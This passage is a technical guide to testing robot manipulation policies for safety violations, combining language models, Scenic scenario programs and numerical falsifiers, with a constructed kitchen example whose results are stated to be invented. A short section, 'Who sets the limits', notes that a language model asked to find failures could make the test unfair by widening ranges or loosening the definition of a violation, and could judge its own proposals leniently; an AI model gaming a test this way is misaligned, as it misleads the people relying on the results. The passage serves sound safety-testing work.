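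To catch the second mistake, the tester can count how many runs include each event in the description. If the arm lifts the mug in 80 runs and the hand moves in none, the trigger is wrong. The tester can also replace the policy with a scripted arm that picks up the mug and then sweeps across the person's path to the kettle. If even this arm never breaks the 5 cm rule, the scenario cannot expose the intended danger.

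### Routes that skip the scenario program

Several manipulation systems turn written descriptions directly into tests, without a scenario program. *LADEV* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to convert structured descriptions into simulator settings. Each description gives the number of objects and can also specify their types and positions, the lighting and the camera position. GPT-4o picks matching objects from a library of 83 and writes the settings in JSON. For large tests, it also writes the descriptions.

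LADEV tested seven VLA models on four tasks in more than 4,000 scenes. GPT-4o also reworded the instructions, and a separate language model discarded versions whose meaning seemed too different from the original. Rewording cut the RT-1-400k model's success rate at picking up an object from 36% to 22%. Replacing familiar objects with unfamiliar ones cut it to 5%. These models are now old, but the rewording method is still useful because a scenario program for the table does not by itself vary the instruction.

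A language model adds less to the scenes themselves. If the description leaves out details, LADEV chooses objects and positions at random, much as VLATest, from the same team, does without a language model. Each settings file also describes only one scene.

SceneSmith uses much more of a model's knowledge of homes. It starts with the walls and doors, then adds furniture and fittings, and finally puts small objects on each surface. At each stage, a designer agent proposes changes, a critic agent scores them, and an orchestrator agent accepts them, requests another attempt or returns to an earlier version. Generative models create most of the objects on request, and a vision-language model estimates physical properties such as weight and friction. As in Izatt and Tedrake's work, the system then separates overlapping objects and lets everything settle.

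SceneSmith's rooms contained 71 objects on average, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier systems. When Pfaff and colleagues simulated gravity, 95.6% of the objects stayed in place, compared with 8% to 61% for earlier systems. In a study, 205 participants judged SceneSmith's rooms more realistic about 92% of the time. Removing the critic cut the cost by 70% and the number of objects by 24%, without a clear effect on people's preferences. That may suit a tester who needs many moderately cluttered kitchens.

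SceneSmith can also test a robot from start to finish. Given a task such as "pick a fruit from the fruit bowl and place it on a plate", a language model writes descriptions of suitable rooms in which the fruit does not start on the plate. SceneSmith builds the rooms and the robot attempts the task. An evaluator agent then checks the objects' positions and rendered images to decide whether the robot succeeded.

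A simple pick-and-place controller succeeded in 16 of 100 scenes, and a deliberately weakened version succeeded in 12. Pfaff and colleagues conclude that the test can distinguish a better policy from a worse one, but the difference is only four scenes. Even if the better controller succeeded in every scene where the weaker one did, so that they differed in only four scenes, chance alone would produce a split as one-sided as four to none one time in eight.

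The evaluator agreed with human judgement in 99.7% of 300 cases, but one that always answered "not done" would have agreed in about 91%. This is because 100 of the cases showed the room before the robot had moved, and most of the others were failures.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the physics engine as well, using a version of Google's video generator Veo 2 trained further on recordings of robots. Given the current views from four cameras and the robot's planned movements, the model generates the frames the cameras would record next. The policy responds to those frames with new movements, and the process repeats for eight seconds. To change the scene, the tester describes the change in words. An image editor applies it to a photograph from the overhead camera, and another version of Veo generates the other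 three views.

The team checked the method against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. In familiar scenes, Veo ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. For one policy, the team also compared four kinds of change to the scene. Veo predicted that extra objects on the table would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The real trials gave almost the same order, and the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.86, though this is only a rough guide with so few conditions.

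The team also looked for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected scenarios that contained a hazard and an ambiguity, such as an imprecise request or a person in the robot's way. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot touched a human hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. Both behaviours also occurred in real tests with props. These examples show that the method can find real hazards, but not how often a policy behaves unsafely.

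Veo is less suitable for measuring a hazard precisely. It still has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. People had to score the videos. Its eight-second videos are too short for the kitchen task, and they don't give the exact positions needed to calculate whether the gripper stayed 5 cm from the hand.

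### Choosing a route for the kitchen

| Route | Control | Realism | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic program written by a model | Explicit ranges, and people who react to the robot | Depends on the simulator and the object models | The same seed gives the same scenes | Cents per program, and very little for each extra scene |
| LADEV | Objects, lighting and camera | Simulated objects against photographs of real places | The tester can save and reload the settings | Model queries for every scene |
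| SceneSmith | A description in words, with details left to the agents | Cluttered rooms with estimated weights and friction | The tester can save a room, but a new request may give a different one | Many model queries and new 3D objects for every room |
| Veo | An edited photograph and an instruction | Lifelike images but unreliable contact | Random noise can change the video | Video generation for every run, and a person to score it |

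A Scenic program suits the kitchen test best because the tester can set when the hand moves and measure its distance from the gripper. SceneSmith can supply the cluttered kitchen by exporting it to MuJoCo. A Scenic program could then place the mug and move the hand, provided the tester gives Scenic the shapes of the other objects. If a Veo video shows the robot touching someone's hand, the tester can rebuild that scene in Scenic and search for the positions and timings that lead to contact.

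## Having a language model choose tests, and joining it to the other tools

A numerical optimiser usually chooses the positions and timings in such a search, but a language model can choose them too. In LLM-Falsifier (Arjomandbigdeli et al., September 2026), a language model reads the results so far and proposes the next test. For a robot arm, it is probably better for the language model to suggest what might go wrong and for an optimiser to choose the exact numbers.

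### One proposal per simulation

Before the search starts, LLM-Falsifier reads the names and ranges of the inputs from the system's files and takes the name of the output from the STL requirement. For the rule that a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds, the prompt contains the formula, the output name "speed" and ten inputs, such as the throttle level at 0 seconds, with a range from 0 to 100. The search then runs in a loop:

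1. The language model returns one test, in this case ten numbers for the throttle and brake.
2. Simulink runs the car model for 50 seconds.
3. A monitor computes the robustness value. If it is negative, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, LLM-Falsifier adds the test and its result to the prompt, and the loop begins again.

In LLM-Falsifier, the language model chooses even the first test, when the history is empty. After that, the prompt keeps the ten most recent tests in the order they ran, including the poor ones. An earlier method, Optimization by PROmpting, requests several candidates at a time and keeps only the best ones in the prompt. LLM-Falsifier requests one at a time because each candidate must be simulated.

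Each entry in the history gives the inputs, the score and the output's value at several moments. In the run that peaked at 119.6, just below the limit, the throttle was fully open at the first three of its seven settings and closed after that. With the throttle open throughout, the car reached 120.2 and broke the rule.

### The critical-time witness

Each entry also includes a critical-time witness, which gives the moment that determined the score and the output values at that moment. For an "always" rule, this is the moment with the smallest margin, and for an "eventually" rule, it is the moment with the largest. For two rules joined by "and", the witness comes from the rule with the lower score.

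When one time operator is nested inside another, LLM-Falsifier finds the witness time in the innermost part of the formula. For example, the kitchen task requires the mug to rest on the tray for one full second. If the best one-second window starts 15.0 seconds into the run and its margin is smallest 0.4 seconds later, the witness is 15.4 seconds. The start of the window would be less useful because changing the mug's position at 15.0 seconds might not affect the score.

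In a hypothetical kitchen run, the hand starts to move at 3 seconds, reaches the kettle at 3.6 seconds and is back at rest by 5 seconds. The smallest gap between the hand and the arm is 30 cm, at 7.8 seconds, as the arm passes the kettle. A language model can work out from this that the hand would meet the arm at the kettle if it started to move at about 7.2 seconds. An optimiser that receives only the start time and the score would need more runs to find that start time.

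The witness describes only the part of the requirement that set the score. If the gripper clears the 5 cm limit by 7 cm and the mug's margin on the tray is 2 cm, the witness describes the mug, not the hand. This is another reason to search for violations of the hand rule separately.

### Results on the competition's requirements

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini set to reason at length, on 21 requirements from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition. In their ranking against the competition's tools, it came first on 14 requirements, including two ties with FReaK, the previous leader. On six requirements, every attempt found a violation in the first simulation.

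The table shows seven of the requirements, including three from the earlier comparison of tools. As before, each cell gives the successful attempts out of ten, with their average number of simulations in brackets. FReaK was the best of the competition's own tools on all seven.

| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | FReaK | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| Low revs | 10 (4.7) | 10 (6.2) | 10 (251) |
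| Car spacing | 10 (9.0) | 10 (111) | 7 (338) |
| A harder rule for the same cars | 5 (59) | 10 (177) | 0 |
| Levitating magnet | 1 (97) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (39) |
| A rule about gear changes | 0 | 10 (8.7) | 1 (923) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45) | 0 |

The top-speed result is less impressive than it looks, because a tester could find the same violation in at most four simulations by trying each pedal fully on or fully off for the whole run. FReaK also needed only one simulation for one of the six requirements, the F-16 one.

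Some first-simulation successes did not depend on understanding the system either. On another magnet requirement, the smaller GPT-5 nano found a violation in its first simulation in all ten attempts, even when the prompt identified the inputs only by number. Random sampling never violated that requirement, and FReaK needed 192 simulations on average. The model's first guess was probably an extreme or round value that happened to work.

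Car spacing is better evidence, because both random sampling and FReaK needed far more simulations. But that result depended on which language model was used. GPT-5 nano succeeded in one attempt out of ten, and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b in none. All three are small models from 2025, and current models reason much better, so these results may understate what the method can now do.

The team added the different kinds of information to the prompt in stages to measure how much each one helps. To save money, they ran these experiments on GPT-5 nano with little reasoning.

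| Contents of the prompt | Top speed | Low revs | Another car-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered inputs and scores | 9 (25.2) | 5 (60.2) | 10 (12.0) |
| Names and the requirement added | 10 (1.4) | 9 (50.7) | 5 (59.0) |
| Output values added | 10 (1.4) | 10 (14.2) | 4 (49.5) |
| Critical-time witness added | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.3) | 7 (29.0) |

For top speed, giving the model the names and the requirement accounted for nearly all of the improvement, cutting the average from 25.2 simulations to 1.4. Low revs is harder because the car has to gain speed while its engine turns slowly, and the output values and the witness helped more there. On the last rule, the extra information made the results worse, so a bare list of numbers is worth trying as well as a full prompt.

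### Where it fails and what it costs

With GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of two of the four rules about gear changes. With gpt-oss-20b, it found a violation of one of those two rules in one of ten attempts. As in Ernst and Fejlek's experiment, the score was often flat because the gear takes only whole values. A pass/fail check on a VLA model would also produce a flat score.

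The method also did badly on systems whose names give few clues about cause and effect. On the magnet rule in the first table, it succeeded once in ten attempts, while random sampling always succeeded.

Cost also led the team to stop each attempt after 100 simulations, although the competition allows 1,500, so a longer search might have turned some failures into successes. The limit does not explain the poor magnet result, because random sampling needed about 39 simulations on average and would succeed within 100 about 93% of the time.

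The experiments cost roughly $100 in model fees. On the car model, each round took an average of 82 seconds with GPT-5 mini and 4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b. LLM-Falsifier needed fewer than ten rounds for most of the rules it broke, so the delay hardly mattered. In the kitchen, 300 rounds at 82 seconds each would take almost seven hours, compared with two and a half hours for 300 rollouts of 30 seconds each.

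Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not test LLM-Falsifier on manipulation. A parameter name such as `reachStart` should help a language model reason about timing, but no parameter name explains why a VLA model overlooks a mug with a green handle. The VLA model's randomness also affects the scores, so if the prompt includes only one score per test, the language model may invent a reason for a difference that is due to chance.

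One remedy that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest is to let the language model explore and have a numerical optimiser make the fine adjustments.

### What exists for manipulation

As of December 2026, no published system appears to combine a language model, a scenario program and a falsifier to test manipulation or home robots. Several systems have some of the parts. LIBERO-Infinity passes Scenic programs to VerifAI's search but has no language model to suggest hazards. SceneSmith uses language models to create rooms and judge the robot's success, but it does not search for failures.

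The closest work, *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), searches for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail to grasp, insert or open it. A program marks numbered points on four pictures of the object. GPT-4o proposes groups of points to move, then ranks the groups by how plausible the new shapes would be and how likely they are to cause a failure. A numerical optimiser moves the chosen points, simulates the robot with each new shape and builds on the shapes with the lowest success rates.

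This design let the team measure the contributions of the language model and the optimiser separately. The table shows how far a robot's grasping success rate fell, relative to the original shape, on average across 22 household objects.

| How the points were chosen | Random changes of shape | Optimised changes |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the marked points | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| By GPT-4o | 65.1% | 76.3% |

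Letting GPT-4o choose the points added about 2 percentage points without the optimiser and about 8 with it. With only 22 objects, the smaller gain could be due to chance. Still, the pattern makes sense, because knowing where to look helps more when the optimiser then searches there thoroughly.

A person sometimes chose better points than GPT-4o. For opening a drawer, hand-picked points cut the success rate by 98.9%, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o's. For inserting a plug, people did better on one of two policies and GPT-4o did better on the other. GPT-4o also did better on grasping. It had particular trouble with parts such as USB connectors, and the tool lets users pick the points for these themselves.

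*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent more freedom. The agent invents manipulation tasks in a simulator, writes the code that checks whether each task succeeded, identifies one systematic weakness and improves the robot's software. On real robots, this software succeeded in 26 of 30 trials after ten minutes of robot time per task, while the best alternative succeeded in 3. This is good evidence that an agent can find weaknesses worth fixing, but the agent was not trying to violate a requirement set by someone else.

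### A combined procedure for the kitchen

The procedure below is a constructed example, and all its results are invented. It has a budget of 300 rollouts.

1. The tester fixes the requirement and the outer limits. The gripper must stay at least 5 cm from the hand. The hand may start to move at any time in the first 25 seconds, at up to 1.2 m per second.
2. The language model receives the kitchen program, these limits and the gripper's recorded path in an ordinary run. It proposes 12 hazard hypotheses. Each has a one-sentence explanation, a Scenic program with two to four free parameters, and an event that must occur for the test to count.
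3. Each program goes through the compile-and-repair loop. If it still fails after three repairs, the tester drops it and requests another.
4. Each of the 12 hypotheses gets ten rollouts, spread evenly over its parameters. This uses 120 rollouts.
5. The three most promising hypotheses get 60 rollouts each, with the cross-entropy method choosing the parameters. This uses the other 180.
6. The results go back to the language model, which can propose new hypotheses if the tester can afford another round.

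The recorded path in step 2 helps the language model put hazards where they matter. When Zhang and colleagues added hazardous objects to scenes for RedVLA, they noted that a robot often ignores objects placed without regard to its task. They therefore first looked for the regions where the robot interacts with objects.

The wording of the request matters too. One prompt in *ARGOS* (2026), a study of hazards for home robots, has the language model break the task into small actions, trace them one by one, and then explain in one sentence how two factors combine to cause harm. *ReGen* (2025) has a language model work backwards from a behaviour, such as a car changing lanes, to situations that would explain it, such as an ambulance coming up behind. In the kitchen, the tester could similarly ask the model what would bring the gripper and the hand to the kettle at the same moment.

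One hypothesis might be that the arm pauses for the hand, sets off again when the hand withdraws, and is then too slow to react when the hand returns. Its program would include these lines:

```
param reachStart = VerifaiRange(2, 12)   # seconds
param pause = VerifaiRange(0.2, 3)       # seconds between reaches

behavior ReachTwice(start, pause, goal):
    do Rest() for start seconds
    do MoveHandTo(goal) for 0.5 seconds
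    do MoveHandTo(restSpot) for 0.5 seconds
    do Rest() for pause seconds
    do MoveHandTo(goal)
```

The ten rollouts test the hypothesis only if, in at least one of them, the arm stops and then moves again before the second reach.

Before using any of the budget, the tester also runs each program with the arm held still. If the person's hand still comes within 5 cm of the gripper, the person caused the violation. In this example, the check removes a hypothesis in which the person grabs the gripper, and the language model supplies a replacement.

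The table shows six of the 12 hypotheses after ten rollouts each. Each rollout's score is the smallest gap between the gripper and the hand, minus 5 cm. The last column averages the three lowest scores, because a single low score from a VLA model may be due to chance.

| Hypothesis | Violations | Three lowest scores, average (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| A hand rests on the tray | 10 | −3.8 |
| The kettle hides the hand from the camera for half the reach | 1 | +0.4 |
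| The hand reaches for the kettle as the arm carries the mug past | 0 | +1.2 |
| The hand withdraws, then reaches again | 0 | +1.9 |
| The lamp is dim | 0 | +4.6 |
| A spoon sticks out of the mug | 0 | +6.8 |

The arm broke the rule every time a hand rested on the tray. This is a real failure because the arm could have waited, but the tester already has ten counterexamples and would learn little from 60 more rollouts. The tester therefore runs the numerical search on the next three hypotheses.

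The search finds 17 violations in 60 rollouts when the kettle hides the hand, most of them when the reach starts between 7 and 8 seconds. The second reach produces four violations, all with a pause of less than 0.8 seconds. The reach past the carried mug produces none, and its lowest score is +0.3 cm.

The language model then receives a short summary of each search, with the number of violations, the parameters of the lowest-scoring runs and their critical-time witnesses. Suppose the witnesses for the reach past the carried mug show that the smallest gaps came after the arm had put the mug down. The language model could then propose a person who reaches for the mug as soon as it is on the tray. An optimiser could not propose this, because it can only change parameters already in the program.

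This division of labour also saves time. Proposals, repairs and summaries take a few dozen language model queries. At 82 seconds each, 30 queries take about 40 minutes, while querying the model to choose every rollout would take almost seven hours.

### Who sets the limits

A language model asked to find failures can easily do so by making the test unfair. If it can set the ranges, it might have the hand move at 5 m per second. It might also broaden the definition of a violation. The tester should therefore keep the requirement and the outer limits in a file that the language model cannot edit. The model can propose a wider range, but a person should decide whether to allow it.

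A search can still find failures when there are limits on what it can change. When Goel and colleagues restricted how far the points on an object could move on average, the new shapes cut grasping success by 58%, compared with 76% without the restriction.

People can also supply the main kinds of hazard. For *EMBGuard* (2026), a project on household risks, human experts used injury and health records to choose seven categories of risk and described three to six ways each could arise. GPT-5.1 then wrote variations on their examples. The result depends on what the experts include. They left out collisions because they thought the policy should handle them, so their list would omit the kitchen's main hazard.

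### Splitting the 300 rollouts

Ten rollouts per hypothesis are too few if the tester only counts violations. If 5% of a hypothesis's scenes lead to a violation, ten rollouts would show no violations about 60% of the time. The graded score makes the first stage useful because it also picks up near misses.

With a pass/fail check, starting with fewer hypotheses would be better. Six hypotheses with 25 rollouts each would leave 150 for the numerical search, and the chance of seeing no violation from the 5% hazard would fall to 28%. But the language model would have half as many chances to suggest something unexpected.

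The tester could also eliminate hypotheses in stages. After the first 120 rollouts, the best six could get ten more each, and then the best three could get 40 each. The total is still 300 rollouts, and a hypothesis with unlucky results in its first ten gets a second chance.

The 60 rollouts in the original plan are also few for a numerical search. Six batches of ten are reasonable for searching over two or three parameters but not over ten parameters, which is a good reason to limit each hypothesis to a few parameters and fix the rest.

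### Keeping the proposals different

Language models tend to return to ideas that have nearly worked. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote a robot's code for stacking cubes. The agent correctly worked out that the gripper was touching the target cube, but ran out of attempts before finding a way to avoid this. The paper suggests that the agent needed restarts or some pressure to try different approaches.

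LLM-Falsifier prompts the language model for a test that differs from those listed in the prompt, which are only the last ten. In a longer search, the model could repeat an earlier test without any sign of the repetition. A tester should keep a complete list of hypotheses, with a one-line result for each.

Other systems enforce variety outside the prompt. *MotionDisco* (2026) has a language model write programs for difficult humanoid movements. It rejects any candidate too similar to an earlier one, and keeps several separate groups of candidates so that one idea can't take over the search. Hu and colleagues run several copies of their agent in parallel. A copy can read a short description of another's experiments and try the same idea, but it has to write its own code.

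In the kitchen, the tester could divide the task into three phases (reaching for the mug, carrying it and moving back) and combine them with four causes (a hidden hand, an unexpected movement, a badly placed object and poor light) to make a grid of 12 cells. Asking the language model for one hypothesis per cell prevents it from producing a dozen versions of the hand reaching for the kettle.

Two programs with different wording can still lead to the same failure, so the tester should compare the runs as well. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares tests by the VLA model's internal activity just before it chooses an action, and discards tests that produce similar activity because they probably expose the same defect. A simpler check for the kitchen is to compare the critical-time witnesses. If two hypotheses both produce their smallest gap as the arm passes the kettle, with the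 hand coming from the same side, the tester needs to keep only one of them.

### Why the proposer should not be the judge

In LLM-Falsifier, a monitor computes every score from the STL formula, so the language model has no influence over whether a test counts as a violation. The kitchen procedure should work the same way. If the language model that predicted trouble from a hidden hand also judged the videos, it might count an ambiguous run as a confirmation. It could also misread the requirement in the same way when choosing the test and when judging the result, and nothing would then reveal the mistake.

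The agent in SimEX writes both the tests and the checks. This is less risky when the goal is to improve software, because trials on a real robot will expose a check that was too lenient. In a safety test, a lenient check could hide the hazard the tester is looking for.

Pfaff and colleagues separated SceneSmith's designer from its critic to reduce bias, and only the designer can change a room. Their experiment gives little support for the separation, since removing the critic had no clear effect on people's preferences. But it measured people's taste in rooms, not the accuracy of verdicts on a robot, so it does not show whether the separation would help in testing.

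Some judgements cannot be written as a formula, such as whether anyone would plausibly rest a hand on the tray. A person should make these judgements, at least for the hypotheses that reach the numerical search. If there are more hypotheses than a person can review, a different language model could check the scenes first, without seeing the explanation given by the model that proposed them. Both models can make the same mistake, so a person should still review a sample.

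### Whether the language model earns its cost

A fair comparison would give every method the same policy, requirement, limits and 300 rollouts. It would also count the cost of the language model and the time that people spend. Four methods would be enough:

| Source of the hypotheses | Choice of parameters within them |
|---|---|
| Language model | Numerical search |
| Person | Numerical search |
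| Language model | Random |
| None, one broad program instead | Numerical search |

The comparison between the first two rows matters most. The person should have the same information as the language model and write the same number of hypotheses. If the person's 12 hypotheses lead to as many different failures, the language model only saves the person the time spent writing them. The last row shows whether separate hypotheses help at all, since a broad program with many parameters might find the same failures.

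Testers should compare the methods by how many distinct failures each finds that recur when the scene is rerun. Comparing total violations would favour a method that repeatedly triggers one easy failure.

Each method also needs to be run many times, because both the language model and the search involve chance. Suppose one method finds a failure in nine of ten attempts and another in five of ten. If the methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. With 18 and 10 successes in 20 attempts, that probability falls to about 1.4%. Twenty attempts of 300 rollouts are 6,000 rollouts per method, which take 50 hours on one simulator if each rollout takes 30 seconds.

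## Checking what a reported failure shows

In the kitchen example, the numerical search found 21 violations, 17 with the hand hidden behind the kettle and four with a second reach. Some may come from the simulator or the monitor, and many are probably repeats of the same failure. The table shows invented results of checking them one step at a time.

| Check | Violations left | What the tester found |
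|---|---|---|
| Replay the scene | 20 | One run passed on replay, because the log lacked the policy's random seed |
| Rule out simulator faults | 18 | In two runs, the gripper pressed the mug into the kettle until it shot away at 9 m per second |
| Rule out impossible tasks | 17 | In one scene, even an arm that retreated at full speed as soon as the hand moved would have come too close |
| Check the monitor | 15 | Two videos showed a clear gap, because the simulator measured to an invisible box around the hand |
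| Repeat the rollouts | 11 | Four scenes broke the rule at most once in ten new rollouts, so they went on a separate list |
| Shrink the scenes | 11 | Only the kettle's position and the timing of the reach mattered |
| Group duplicates | 3 groups | Most scenes showed the arm carrying the mug past a hidden hand |

### Replays, faults and impossible tasks

To replay a violation, the tester loads the saved scene and random seed and runs the same software versions. If the violation does not recur, either the saved file is incomplete or something outside the scene affects the result. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) had the second problem in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, when they tested a self-driving car in simulation and on a track. They simulated each of four tests five times with identical settings, and the car's path varied although the simulator was deterministic.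 The variation came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator. They suggest that tests whose paths vary little in simulation are more likely to reproduce on the track.

Simulator faults usually leave traces in the record that a script can look for, such as overlapping objects, a mug that jumps between two time steps, or a contact force greater than the gripper can produce.

Inspecting simulated failures cannot reveal simulator faults that make the robot look better than it is. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a low-cost arm and its surroundings. The policy GR00T N1.7 put a single object into a bin in all nine simulated runs but in only three of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily pushed it out of place, and moving the bin more than half an inch counted as a failure. Weighing the real bin would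 have exposed the mismatch.

If a person can complete the task in a scene by steering the arm, the task is possible. In *RoboDojo* (2026), people steering the robots succeeded every time on 18 real tasks, while the best policy succeeded in 12.8% of runs. In the kitchen scene, the person should see only what the robot's cameras show, because someone watching from across the simulated room can avoid a hand behind the kettle that the policy never sees. Adding a second camera may do more to prevent that failure than retraining the policy.

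A tester can spot a faulty monitor when the video of a reported violation looks harmless. In the driving test, the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from a pedestrian, measured between their centres. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper but only 0.95 m from its side. If we ignore the pedestrian's width, a pedestrian 2.4 m from the car's centre is 30 cm from the bumper when in front of the car, but almost 1.5 m from the bodywork when beside it. The monitor reported both as violations. A tester can catch such errors by watching each violation at its critical moment and recomputing the distance with separate code. Testers should check some of the passing runs the same way, since a monitor can also miss violations.

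### Repeating the rollouts

Suppose a scene led to two violations in four rollouts. The 95% exact confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 7% to 93%, so the arm may nearly always fail there or hardly ever. For this reason *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends stating the number of trials as well as the percentage. The interval narrows slowly:

| Failures | 95% exact interval |
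|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 7–93% |
| 5 of 10 | 19–81% |
| 10 of 20 | 27–73% |
| 50 of 100 | 40–60% |

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) likewise estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real rollouts. It adds that the strength of a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of rollouts. For example, a hundred runs with one new mug provide little evidence about mugs in general.

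The worst scenes in a search also look worse than they are. Imagine 100 scenes in which the arm fails 20% of the time, with four rollouts each. The chance that a given scene fails at least three times is

4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ ≈ 2.7%,

so about three of the 100 will do so by luck. They will top the list with an apparent failure rate of 75% or more. *SuperSuit* (2026) describes the same bias in the other direction, where reporting the best of three saved versions of a policy makes its success rate look too high.

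A tester can check a reported failure by running new rollouts of the scene and excluding the ones that led to the report. If the tester runs ten new rollouts per scene and keeps the scenes that fail at least five times, they would keep 98% of scenes with a true failure rate of 75%, but only about 3% of scenes with a true failure rate of 20%.

A scene below the cutoff is still a real finding. An arm that comes too close to a person's hand in one run out of 20 may be a more serious problem than one that drops a mug every time. The new rollouts show how often the violation happens, but the tester still has to decide how much it matters.

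### Shrinking the scene and grouping duplicates

Most details of a failing scene have nothing to do with the failure. To find the ones that do, the tester resets one detail at a time to an ordinary value and runs the scene again. Suppose a kitchen scene has a dim lamp, a spoon in the mug, a heavy mug, a kettle 20 cm to the left of its usual place and a reach that starts at 7.4 seconds, and the arm breaks the rule in eight of ten rollouts. It still breaks the rule in eight of ten with a normal lamp, seven without the spoon and eight with a lighter mug. It breaks the rule in none when the kettle is back in its usual place, and in none when the reach starts at 4 seconds. The failure therefore depends only on the kettle's position and the reach's start time. Testing the five details took 50 rollouts.

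If the failure persists after the tester resets a detail to its ordinary value, that detail should stay at that value while the tester tries the next. Otherwise, the tester could miss causes that are each enough to produce the failure. For example, if a dim lamp and a heavy mug were two such causes, resetting only one at a time would never stop the failure, and the tester would wrongly dismiss both.

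Which details cause a failure also depends on the policy. In ManiGuard, each altered version of a task changes only the target's colour, the instruction, the objects' location or the background. Peng and colleagues found that a new background or target colour hurt π0.5 most, while rewording the instruction eliminated nearly all of SmolVLA's safe successes. A scene shrunk to the details that make one policy fail may therefore not make another fail.

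Duplicates are easier to spot in small scenes, but similar scenes can fail for different reasons. On the track, Fremont and colleagues repeated two scenes that had failed in simulation, and the car's logs indicated three different causes. In one run of the first scene, the software stopped detecting the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In another run, the software kept switching between yielding and overtaking. In one run of the second scene, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. These faults need different repairs, so it is better to group runs by what went wrong than by where the objects stood.

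### Taking failures to real equipment

The track study is the clearest test of whether failures found with Scenic and VerifAI recur outside the simulator. The car had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. VerifAI ran 1,294 random samples from the program, and 2% of them broke the 2.5 m rule. The team picked seven scenes and ran them 23 times with a real car and the dummy on a motorised platform.

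| Result in simulation | Scenes | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenes | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs that simulation had marked unsafe, 62.5% were unsafe in the physical tests, and 93.3% of those it had marked safe were safe. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. But they repeat only seven scenes, only two of which had failed in simulation. Individual runs could also differ greatly from the simulation. In the one run that simulation had wrongly marked safe, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in the simulator. Some of the difference may come from the test equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

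This evidence comes from driving, which involves no gripping. For manipulation, Zhao and colleagues tested retrained policies on a real arm but did not recreate the failing scenes there, so the closest counterpart is Goel and colleagues' work on object shapes. They 3D-printed two of the altered plugs their search had found and had a real arm try to insert each one 40 times. The arm succeeded 22.5% of the time with one and 55% with the other, close to the 25% and 45% in simulation. It succeeded 90% of the time with the original plug. In 20 grasping trials per object, altering a mustard bottle cut success from 80% to 30%, and altering a screwdriver cut it from 90% to 35%.

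All four printed shapes therefore caused trouble in the physical trials. But the team didn't print any altered shapes that had been harmless in simulation, so the trials don't show how often the simulator misses a failure.

Hickok's experiment compares simulated and real outcomes, although no search chose its scenes. Five policies each attempted the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the real arm, for 225 pairs of runs. Hickok reports that 57 pairs succeeded only in simulation and ten only in reality. Combined with the success totals, these counts show that 89 of the 99 simulated failures (90%) also failed on the real arm, but only 69 of the 126 simulated successes (55%) also succeeded there. This reverses the pattern in the driving study, where simulated passes were more reliable than simulated failures. The difficulty of the tasks explains part of the 90%, since 65% of all real runs failed.

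An unsafe behaviour found in simulation can also occur on a real robot, even if it occurs at a different rate. Peng and colleagues found almost no correlation between simulated and real violation rates, but they saw GR00T knock an object over before opening a drawer in both settings. A confirmed counterexample is therefore more useful as a test to try on the real arm, with a dummy hand in the kitchen example, than as a prediction of how often the failure will happen.

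### Why a search's failure rate is not a deployment risk

A search looks for scenes that fail, so the share of failures it reports depends on the search as well as the robot. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) used a search to arrange obstacles for ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot. An early navigation algorithm succeeded in 40.3% of the 429 tests generated against it. A newer algorithm succeeded in 71.2% of those tests and in 68.3% of the 422 tests generated against the newer algorithm. Comparing 40.3% with 68.3% is fairer than comparing 40.3% with 71.2%, because the first set of tests targeted the older algorithm's weaknesses. None of the three figures shows how often the robot would get stuck in a factory.

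Independent random draws from a scenario program can be used to estimate how often a policy fails. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 draws is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so 300 draws without a failure give a 95% upper bound on r of about 1%. The bound applies only to that policy in that simulator, under the program's distribution of scenes. It does not hold for 300 rollouts of an adaptive search, because the search may have drawn 250 of them from one corner of the table.

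A search can still yield an estimate if it draws its scenes at random from a known distribution q. Each failure then counts with the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p is the program's own distribution. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights over all failing runs, divided by the total number of runs. For this to work, q must give some probability to every scene that could fail.

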